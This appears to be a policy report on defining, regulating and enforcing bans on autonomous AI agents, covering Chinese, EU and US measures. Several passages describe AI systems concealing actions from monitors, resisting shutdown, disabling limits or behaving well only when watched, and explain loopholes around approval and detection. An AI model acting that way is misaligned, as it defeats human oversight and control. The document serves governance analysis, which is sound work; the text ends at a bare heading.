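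Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest score for actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for human involvement, meaning that at least some of their agents never consulted the user. The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools, which makes it hard to tell from the code everything a system can do. This is a serious weakness for a ban, because inspectors who cannot agree on what a system can do will have trouble showing that it is illegal.

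The human-input setting can also be misleading. Even when it is set to "always", an AutoGen agent may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. An inspector who checked only for a human in the loop would find one in two of the applications, but in both, one sub-agent consulted a person while the sub-agents doing the work did not.

Code inspection is still useful as a first check. It is cheap, carries no risk of the agent causing harm during the test, and could cover many open-source projects. Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so a rule requiring safer defaults might change many agents without anyone having to classify each one.

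Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how people and agents interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a tester provides approvals, then advice, then more direct help until the agent passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. An outside body could use the results to certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

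This test would show things the code does not, but it again partly measures competence. An agent that never asks for help and usually fails would not count as level 5, even though nobody is supervising it. A better underlying model could also move an agent up a level without any change to the scaffold, which fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a separate design choice.

### Counting unsupervised actions

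*AI Agents Should be Regulated*, by Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research, proposes a simpler measure, the number of actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. Osogami assumes that developers can find and remove actions that are harmful by themselves, and that combining a few harmless actions adds little risk. Nobody can be confident that the same is true of thousands or millions of actions that a system has optimised to reach a goal.

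The rule extends the limit gradually. If experience shows that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions has very low risk, regulators may treat sequences of *T* actions as low-risk and allow them. They could also allow a longer sequence that closely resembles one already known to be safe.

One advantage of a measure based on an agent's actions is that they can be observed directly, unlike their full effects on the world. The measure also avoids some problems with limits on computation. Models differ greatly in how efficiently they use computation, several copies can work in parallel, and an agent can save the results of one run for use in another.

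It is hard to know that every sequence of actions of a given length is safe. If an agent can choose from 20 actions at each step, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions. Testers would have to rely on a sample, which could miss a rare sequence that causes a disaster. A limit on consecutive actions is therefore easier to defend as a precaution than as a line between safe and unsafe systems.

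### Agency sliders and ceilings

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency inside the model. They argue that current tests mix agency with intelligence, and they offer three properties to separate the two. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences and decision patterns are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it continues toward a goal after setbacks, changing its strategy if necessary.

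As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Boddy and Joseph propose reading and adjusting the activations with an "agency slider" for each property.

1. Researchers record activations while the model works through multi-step scenarios involving the property, such as continuing or giving up after a failed attempt.
2. They use these records to train linear probes, which are simple formulas that give each activation a weight. A reader probe turns the activations into a score for the property. A control probe supplies a direction in which to push the activations to change it.
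3. They select the layers where a push has the largest effect on behaviour in a separate set of tasks.
4. Whoever deploys the agent chooses a target between −1 and 1 for the property.
5. While the model runs, a controller compares the reader's score with the target and changes the activations at each selected layer:

   *h* ← *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction and *α* is the strength of the push. The controller adjusts *α* to bring the score toward the target.
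6. A regulator sets a ceiling on the property and bans developing or deploying systems above it. The ceiling could be lower for sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure.

To make settings comparable, researchers would calibrate the controller so that a push of strength 1 moves the reader's score by one standard deviation on a standard set of tests. Insurers could also use the scores to set premiums.

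Boddy and Joseph propose this method but do not validate it, and they say it still needs empirical testing across different uses and types of agent. They build on Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It is unclear whether the same technique would work for goal persistence, which may depend on many steps rather than on one fact about the current conversation.

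In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, strongly boosting the activity linked to refusal also blocked harmless tool calls or damaged the output. A slider for agency might similarly make an agent less useful without making it much safer.

A ceiling on preference rigidity could weaken a safety-tuned model's refusals along with its unwanted preferences, unless the probes could distinguish between them. For example, a model that refuses to help with fraud in every setting has a very consistent preference.

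### Capability, including what someone could easily add

A law could cover any system above a set level of capability, whatever its design. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published in September 2026, applies to a system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed people's in many kinds of task. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

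Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill itself refers to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. A system that matches but does not surpass people on many tasks would meet the threshold in the summary but not the one in the bill.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal on testing advanced AI, also uses the phrase about easy modification. Its definition of superintelligence is narrower, because a system must have all three listed characteristics or be easy to modify so that it has them. The three are the ability to operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", cognitive ability broadly at or above human level, and the potential to change its own functions in ways that could escape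 human control.

A definition that includes models that are easy to modify into agents addresses a loophole. Otherwise, a company could sell a powerful model as a chatbot and leave customers to add the loop that makes it an agent. A useful scaffold can take as little as 100 lines of code, so almost any model is easy to turn into an agent of some kind.

But "easily" has no obvious limit. It could refer to the money, time or skill the modification requires. A model's legal status can also change after its release. If someone publishes a much better scaffold that anyone can download, a legal model might become illegal even though its developer has done nothing. A workable law would probably need to specify a budget and a level of expertise, and give developers time to respond to new scaffolds.

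The Sanders-Casar bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. A broad reading of the second characteristic could cover a coding assistant that edits the file containing its standing instructions. The bill would need to define these terms narrowly to avoid banning ordinary products that are far from superintelligent.

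### Applying the definitions to five cases

The table gives the most natural reading of each definition. Some entries are debatable, which would also be true in court.

| Definition | Chatbot with web search | Assistant that asks before each edit | Same assistant overnight | Script that calls a model once | Team with one supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's five functions | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
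| CSET's characteristics | Low | Medium | High | Very low | Very high |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Tool call or multi-step agent | Top level | Top level | Bottom level | Top level |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator | Collaborator or approver | Approver or observer | Observer | Approver |
| Osogami: actions in a row | A few | A few | Hundreds | One | Thousands, if pooled |
| Boddy and Joseph | Needs a reading | Needs a reading | Possibly the same reading as in the daytime | Needs a reading | Separate readings, but none for the team |
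| Sanders-Casar capability test | Depends on the model | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |

The daytime and overnight assistants are the hardest pair to separate, because they are the same product with a different setting. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts both at the top, since both write code and run it. A ban on the top level would therefore stop the developer from using the assistant even if the developer approved every edit. Feng and colleagues' roles and Osogami's count separate the two better because they reflect how involved the person is.

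However, the user-based scale gives the morning script a high rating, because nobody takes part while it runs and the manager who receives the email is only an observer. This is surprising, since the script can do only one thing and there is very little risk of people losing control of it. Feng and colleagues would explain this as high autonomy with low agency, so a law that used their scale would need a second test of what the system can do.

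By contrast, a ban that copied China's definition could prohibit a large share of the chatbots now in use. A chatbot that chooses its own search terms, reads the results and keeps the conversation in memory has some version of all five functions in that definition.

The capability test gives the same result in every column. If the model is above the threshold, even the morning script is illegal, because someone could easily replace the script with a more powerful scaffold. If the model is below the threshold and no easy modification would raise it above, the law permits the overnight assistant and the team. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but it doesn't address an agent of ordinary ability that deletes a company's files.

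The number of people on the team is a poor measure of how well they supervise. If each of the 20 agents requests 30 approvals an hour, the supervisor has to decide on one every six seconds. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may start approving requests without considering them. They also point out that an agent that needs only a quick approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

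### How developers could redesign around a definition

Each definition gives developers a reason to change whatever it measures, even if the agent's behaviour stays much the same.

A definition that lists required functions encourages developers to remove one. If a system must have memory to count as an agent, a company could sell it without memory and let customers connect a separate storage service. If a law banned only the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale of agent autonomy, a developer could replace free code execution with a few hundred prewritten functions. The system would then count as a multi-step agent, a lower level, though it could still do most of the same work.

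The obvious way to get around a definition based on the user's role is to add approvals that mean very little. The agent could ask once at the start for permission to do everything, or treat silence as consent, like the AutoGen agent with an automatic reply. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system. That is reasonable for designing software, but a law would have to require a human user, because otherwise one model could approve another's actions.

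Limits on consecutive actions encourage developers to fit more into each action. A model could write one program that makes 200 edits, then run it with a single command. A developer could also split the work into many short runs. For example, the morning script could run every minute instead of once a day and save the model's reply in a file that it includes in the next request. If the script also carries out whatever action the reply specifies, it has become an agent loop, even though each run still calls the model only once.

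An internal measure such as an agency slider can miss behaviour that comes from the scaffold. A model with low goal persistence might give up after one failed test, but the scaffold can start it again. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also remove the controller. If the law used a capability threshold, developers could avoid it by dividing the work among several specialised models, none of which matches people across a broad range of tasks. The law could instead apply its test to the combined system.

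Combining two of the tests would avoid many of the errors in the table. A law could cover a system if a model selects its actions and the scaffold carries out more than a set number of consequential actions toward the same goal without a person's consent. This definition would exclude the chatbot because its searches would not count as consequential, the daytime assistant because it has consent for its edits, and the morning script because its programmer chose its only action in advance. It would cover the overnight assistant once it passed the limit, and the team if the law added its members' actions together.

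A law could count effects, such as files changed, payments made or messages sent, which would make it harder to hide 200 edits inside one command. Counting them for each goal, rather than for each run, would also cover a script that starts every minute. Fixed programs such as Agentless would remain legal. That seems acceptable if the main concern is systems choosing their own actions without supervision, but not if the main concern is capability.

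The word "consequential" is the weak point. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may have difficulty telling which actions need approval, and lawmakers would have the same difficulty deciding this in advance. They could publish a list of such actions and update it. A possible starting point is the Chinese policy, which calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone.

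Officials would also need records of what each agent did. All ten applications in Cihon and colleagues' sample kept logs or displayed their activity in some form, so the records may often exist already. But those were open-source projects, whose code anyone could inspect, and a log stored on the user's computer helps a regulator only if the user hands it over.

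## What limits on agents have governments adopted or proposed?

Governments have mostly avoided these problems of definition by restricting something narrower than agents in general. Chinese authorities have reportedly warned state bodies not to install one particular scaffold. The European Union attaches duties to certain uses and to the most capable models. American bills would regulate emergency shutdown, self-improvement, superintelligence or agents' access to websites. Several of these measures would barely affect the agent that fixes bugs overnight.

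| What the measure restricts | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installing one scaffold on office computers | Chinese notices about OpenClaw | Internal notices, known from a press report |
| Which decisions an agent may take, and in which sectors | Chinese Implementation Opinions | Government policy, with detailed rules still to come |
| High-risk uses and the most capable models | EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
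| Agents' access to large online platforms | AI AGENT Act (US Senate) | Introduced in July |
| Running a powerful system without a way to stop it | AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | In committee |
| AI that improves itself | Human Control Over AI Act (US House) and a Californian package | Federal bill announced in September; Californian package introduced on 7 December |
| Superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | Unveiled in September |

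### China: one scaffold restricted, the rest encouraged

The Chinese notices come closest to a ban on a scaffold. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received warnings in early March against installing OpenClaw on office devices, on security grounds. Several also had to report existing installations to their superiors so that the software could be checked and possibly removed.

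The notices apply to the software that runs the loop, whichever model it calls. By naming a product, the authorities avoided having to define an agent, but they also made the rule very narrow. A rival scaffold that works the same way would be exempt unless they named it too. The notices as reported also cover only office devices in state bodies, so they resemble an employer's rule about what staff may install more than a law governing the public.

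Two months later, the government published a policy for agents generally, the Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026. It calls for boundaries between decisions an agent can make by itself, decisions that need authorisation and decisions left to the user, but does not say which actions belong in each group. For the login bug, one possible division would let the agent edit code and run tests by itself, require authorisation before it released the repaired login page to customers, and leave any decision to delete customer accounts to the developer. Geopolitechs points out that ordinary product decisions, such as whether an agent can pay a bill, delete a file or email a customer, may now become regulatory questions.

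The policy also gives users a right to know what an agent does and "ultimate decision-making authority" over its autonomous actions. The translated text does not make clear whether a developer must be able to veto each change before the agent makes it, or only to read the log and reverse changes afterward. An agent running overnight, with the developer checking its work the next morning, would comply only under the second reading.

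In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the relevant sector's authority decide which applications to permit, and can require companies to file details of their agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The same coding agent could therefore face light supervision at a games company but need prior permission at a hospital. If officials left a use off the permitted list, agents would be banned for that use.

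The policy is less clear about what companies must do now. Many items direct officials to study or explore measures, such as a registration platform that would give agents digital identities, or the use of blockchain to keep traceable records of agents' actions. The policy also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but these have not yet been written. In the official notice, Xinhua calls the document "implementation guidelines" and gives no date when it becomes enforceable. The notice also mentions 19 kinds of application that the government wants to develop.

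Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can always limit an agent's computing quota, credit and permissions, or shut it down. Cohen, by contrast, thinks a sufficiently capable planner has a reason to remove those limits. The Chinese experts' argument is good for current products, provided that someone sets the limits, but much weaker for the future systems that worry Cohen.

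### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Lawmakers drafted it before agents were in wide use, and it has no category for them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

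Some of the Act's rules apply to every AI system, including its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Commission notes that developers may have to build safeguards into agents to comply with these bans. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. None of these rules limits how long an agent may run or how many steps it may take without human involvement.

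The Act's heavier duties, such as continuous risk management, apply mainly to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include the courts and access to education. Neither criterion depends on autonomy, so an agent with full access to a company's command line might not be high-risk, even though a modest program that ranks university applicants could be.

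Intended use is an awkward test for a general-purpose agent because the same agent can rank job applicants and fix login bugs. If a provider could escape the high-risk rules by describing its agent as an office assistant, the rules would miss many systems with serious effects. In May 2026, the European Commission proposed a way to classify such systems in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). As Gardhouse and colleagues describe the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials otherwise indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company could not avoid the classification by forbidding applicant ranking in its terms of service if its instructions showed customers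 how to do it.

This reading could bring many agents under the high-risk rules, but it is not settled. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, describe the guidelines as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the draft also deals with agentic systems and human involvement, and the Commission took comments until 23 June and planned to adopt a final version afterwards. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

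Any rule on agents must handle the common case where one company trains the model and another builds the product. Under the same amendments, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. It can avoid having to do this by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, and cautious providers will presumably do so. The customer would then have the legal responsibility without the information needed to carry it out. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to widen such information gaps anyway, because a model's developer cannot foresee every risk that arises with a particular scaffold and set of tools.

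The Act takes agentic ability into account more directly when it regulates models. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Developers of these models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, and regulators then presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The Code requires them to assess four risks in every case:

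- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Developers have to test the model with tools and a scaffold as well as on single requests. This is sensible, given evidence that refusals in chat poorly predict what a model does as an agent. The Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty and later improvements in capability, similar to the buffer others have proposed for scaffolds nobody has built yet. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

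EU rules therefore already include a conditional ban on deploying a model that would be too dangerous as an agent, but in practice the developer does much of the assessing, although outside evaluators also take part. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving companies so much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents, and that regulators lack the money and technical staff to check the assessments.

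Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's high-risk rules set the right requirements. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Testers can easily measure this for a system that labels images by comparing its answers with known ones. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single decision is correct. The requirement that a system be robust to errors and changing conditions suits agents better, but Gardhouse and colleagues expect developers to have difficulty meeting it.

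For an agent left to fix bugs overnight, the Act would mostly affect the company that trained the model. The developer running the agent would have few duties unless the code belonged to a high-risk system.

### American bills on access and shutdown

The American measures are all proposals. Any federal bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

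Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would help agents spread. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was pending in the Senate commerce committee. The details below come from the discussion draft Warner released in June (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

The draft would let anyone who uses an online platform with more than 50 million American customers appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings on their behalf. The platform would have to provide an interface for such agents on fair terms, and could not give its own agent better access than a competitor's. An agent could never have more access than its user.

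In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could accept the provider's own declaration that it meets the terms, and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent could therefore apparently start work before anyone had examined it. The agent would owe its user duties that no contract could remove. It would have to act with the care of a prudent person, put the user's interests ahead of its own, and keep real-time records that the user can see. It could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific consent. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

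Platforms could refuse agents whose providers had not registered, agents that repeatedly facilitated fraud, and agents whose users had withdrawn consent. They could also set security standards, but would have to explain any refusal to the provider and the FTC and allow time to fix the problem.

The draft bill treats a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so a hobbyist with a home-made version of AutoGPT would have to register before connecting it to one of these interfaces. This is a form of licensing that applies when the agent acts and does not restrict the scaffold's code. But it has a large gap because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user. Many web agents already work this way, so some people may see little reason to register.

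The bill also does not settle who pays for mistakes. The law firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The firm also asks to what extent compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) comes closer to limiting agents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system.

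The text applies only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that operate a product incorporating someone else's model are covered, so a business that only builds scaffolds could qualify if it were large enough. The text probably would not cover a company that publishes a model's weights for others to run without operating the model itself.

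Covered companies would have 15 days to report four kinds of incident to the Department of Homeland Security:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

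The last item is very broad. The bill's examples include a system that alters safety restrictions without authorisation. Read literally, that could cover a coding agent that changes a permission setting to finish a harmless repair.

Once the department determines that an incident has occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department would also have to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure, and could ask companies to prepare to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version.

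The bill does not limit autonomy in advance. An agent may run all night and take thousands of steps without consulting anyone, as long as its provider can stop it. That rule is reasonable for an agent that has begun deleting the wrong files, but it offers less protection against the danger Cohen describes, because a shutdown can be ordered only after an incident, and the order achieves little if the system has already disabled the switch. The rules could require companies to prepare milder steps for when there is a credible risk of an incident, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability, but the company would apparently decide whether to use them early.

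The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Congress could close this gap by covering any test that affects an outside computer.

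In late November, the bill was still before the House homeland security committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He will have more influence over the agenda in January because he won the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats.

### Bills on self-improvement and superintelligence

Two proposals would temporarily ban AI that improves itself. Representative Ro Khanna announced the federal one, the Human Control Over AI Act, in September 2026. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays CNBC's account of Khanna's summary of the bill. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models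 and set standards for test environments and kill switches. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory, and employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties.

This ban would restrict what an agent may work on, but not how the agent is designed. A company could run a bug-fixing agent on a login page, but not on the code that trains the agent's successor if that successor then worked on the code that trains the next one. The difficult cases involve scaffolds. ReCreate, for example, improved agents by rewriting their scaffolds without changing the underlying model's weights. If "model" in the final text means only the weights, such improvements would remain legal. If it means the whole system, the ban could cover a coding agent that updates its own notes after each job.

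KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a California state senator introduced a package on 7 December that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure there are emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems.

Federal law could limit what states do in this area. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An outline that Trahan published in November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had followed.

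A milder federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would not restrain any agent, but a moratorium would be hard to apply without a way to detect self-improvement.

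The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most sweeping American proposal. Besides the permanent prohibition, it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to Cappelletti, companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The agency would monitor systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

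Cappelletti reported on 23 September that the sponsors were unveiling the bill, though MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September. He reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control the House from January, which may improve the prospects for AI legislation, but a majority might still not vote for a pause.

A pause on advanced models would slow some progress that a ban on agents would not, but engineers could keep improving the scaffolds around existing models during the pause. How much the pause slowed progress would depend on whether this work counted as "advanced AI development", which the sponsors do not specify in their summary.

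### Human approval as a substitute for a ban

Most of these measures require someone's approval, but they differ in who approves what. The Chinese policy would require users to authorise some of an agent's decisions. Under Warner's draft, a user would authorise an agent once, within a stated scope, and the agent could then act until the user revoked permission. The Khanna and Sanders-Casar bills would require an agency to approve a system before a company deploys it, and would give users no say in individual decisions. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though Gardhouse and colleagues consider its approach ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without people.

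Only approval of individual actions could replace a ban on unsupervised agents, because the other kinds let the agent work unsupervised once someone has said yes. How well it would do so depends on how many harmful actions reach a person, and on how many of those the person rejects. Let *a* be the share of harmful actions that go ahead without review and *c* the share of reviewed ones that the reviewer catches. The share that gets through is

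*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see. If they see all of them, 20% get through. If users have switched off approval for half of them, 60% get through, and training reviewers to catch 95% of what they see would only reduce that share to 52.5%. A legislator would then achieve more by making approval harder to switch off than by improving the reviewers.

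Product settings suggest that the share of agent actions no person reviews can be large. Most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected let some agents work without consulting the user, and Claude Code's automated filter now does much of the reviewing by default. These settings do not show how often the unreviewed actions are harmful, or how carefully people read the approval requests they receive.

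People can also make an agent's decisions worse. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Employees talked Claude into steep discounts, and the shop lost money. The employees were acting as customers rather than supervisors, but the example matters for any law that accepts consent from "a human" without specifying whose interests that person must serve.

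Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Results improved substantially in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the AI supervisor helped. Still, good results with one group of users may not carry over to another, which is a reason for caution about letting a second model give the approval that a law requires.

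Agents may also behave better when they expect monitoring, so a clean record under supervision is weaker evidence than it seems that they will behave well without it. A user might approve every step for a month, see nothing wrong and then switch approval off, when the agent may have behaved well only because it was being checked.

Approval works best for actions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to reverse. A person can judge whether to pay a $900 invoice, but a request to run a long script is much harder to judge because the reviewer has to read the script to know what it does. Approval also does little to prevent harm that appears only when several steps combine. A reviewer who saw the simulated bank's split transfers one at a time might have approved both. Cohen's long-term planners pose a larger version of this problem, since each step of a months-long plan could look acceptable.

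The effect of an approval rule therefore depends on which actions need approval. Requiring consent for every edit would stop the overnight run, but if a law required it only before the repaired login page went live, the agent could do nearly all of the work by morning, and the developer could read the changes before releasing them.

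## How could a ban be enforced?

Suppose a law required a person to approve every edit, and the developer with the login bug switched off the approval check and went home. There would be no victim to complain, so officials would depend on someone else noticing the run. They would need a control point, a place in the supply chain where someone can see or stop an agent. Each of the six main control points gives only a partial view.

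| Control point | What is visible | Who could act | Lawful use that looks the same | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training runs and test results | The developer, or a regulator that receives its reports | Training for ordinary coding products | Scaffolds that other people add later |
| Model access provider | Requests, tool lists, account details | The provider | Runs whose steps a person approved | Models on users' own computers |
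| Cloud company | Customer's identity, amount and timing of computation | The cloud company | Scientific computing, security testing | Private hardware |
| Software repository | Published code | The repository or a court | Research and testing tools | Private code and existing copies |
| Website the agent visits | Traffic and account activity | The website | People using ordinary browser tools | Work that never touches the website |
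| Organisation deploying the agent | Settings, logs and purpose | Managers, auditors, inspectors | The same product with approval switched on | Individuals working alone |

### Model developers

The proposed ban on long-term planning agents would apply when they are built. Bengio and colleagues also wanted mandatory reporting and controls on the resources used to build such agents. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator could deal with each of them individually.

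The resources a company uses don't show what it is building, though. LawZero's Predictor needs the same kind of chips as a planner, and a report of how much computing a company used would not show which one it was building. The regulator would also have to know what the model is rewarded for and how long its training tasks last. Even that could be ambiguous, because ordinary coding products are trained in similar ways.

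Controls on training would not affect the developer with the login bug, who did not train a model. But Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies that make models monitor what other people build with them by following agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media, and test their models again when a new technique appears. This would help identify the scaffolds that add a lot of capability, but not the people running them.

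### Companies that provide access to models

Most agents reach their model over the internet, through its developer or another company that hosts it. The scaffold's requests include the list of tools and the record of the run, so the provider can often tell that a loop is running. The provider also has the customer's account details and can close the account, even if the customer is in another country. Goemans and colleagues mention a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic found and disrupted the operation.

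It is harder for the provider to tell whether a person approved each step, because approval happens in the scaffold, often on the customer's own computer. If a test result arrives half a second after the model requested the test, nobody had time to review that request. But the developer may have approved all test runs in advance, which the law might allow.

Even a very accurate detector could wrongly flag more accounts than it correctly caught if banned agents were rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which run banned agents, and its detector catches 99% of those 1,000 but also flags 1% of the other accounts.

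- Banned agents flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Lawful users flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990
- Share of flags that are right: 990 / 100,980 ≈ 1%

If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 100 lawful customers for each banned agent. If staff spent ten minutes checking each flag, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year. For half the flags to be correct, the provider would have to reduce the share of lawful customers it flags from 1% to about 0.01% without missing more of the banned agents.

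The share of flags that are correct depends on how much the law prohibits. If it covered ordinary coding agents and a million of the accounts ran them, the same detector would flag 990,000 banned agents and 90,000 lawful users, so 92% of its flags would be correct. But the provider would have to act against about a tenth of its customers.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model may have no provider. Someone who has downloaded the parameters can run the model on the same computer as their scaffold, in which case no outside company receives a record of the run or has an account to close. The original developer can stop distributing the model, but existing copies will keep working.

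Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model on its index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag in overall capability had averaged four months since January. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products a commercial success.

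If the gap between open and closed models stays about the same, a ban that relied on the providers of closed models would delay determined users' access to a given level of ability by about four to seven months. That delay could help against a new kind of attack if defenders used it to fix weaknesses. It would do little to stop someone who needs only the hacking ability that the best closed models had last spring.

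The largest open-weight models are expensive to run because they need several data-centre chips, and many users pay a company to host the model for them. That company then becomes the access provider and can see the requests. If a user instead rents the machines and installs the model, the cloud company is the only outside business that can still observe the work, and it sees less than a hosting company would.

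### Cloud companies

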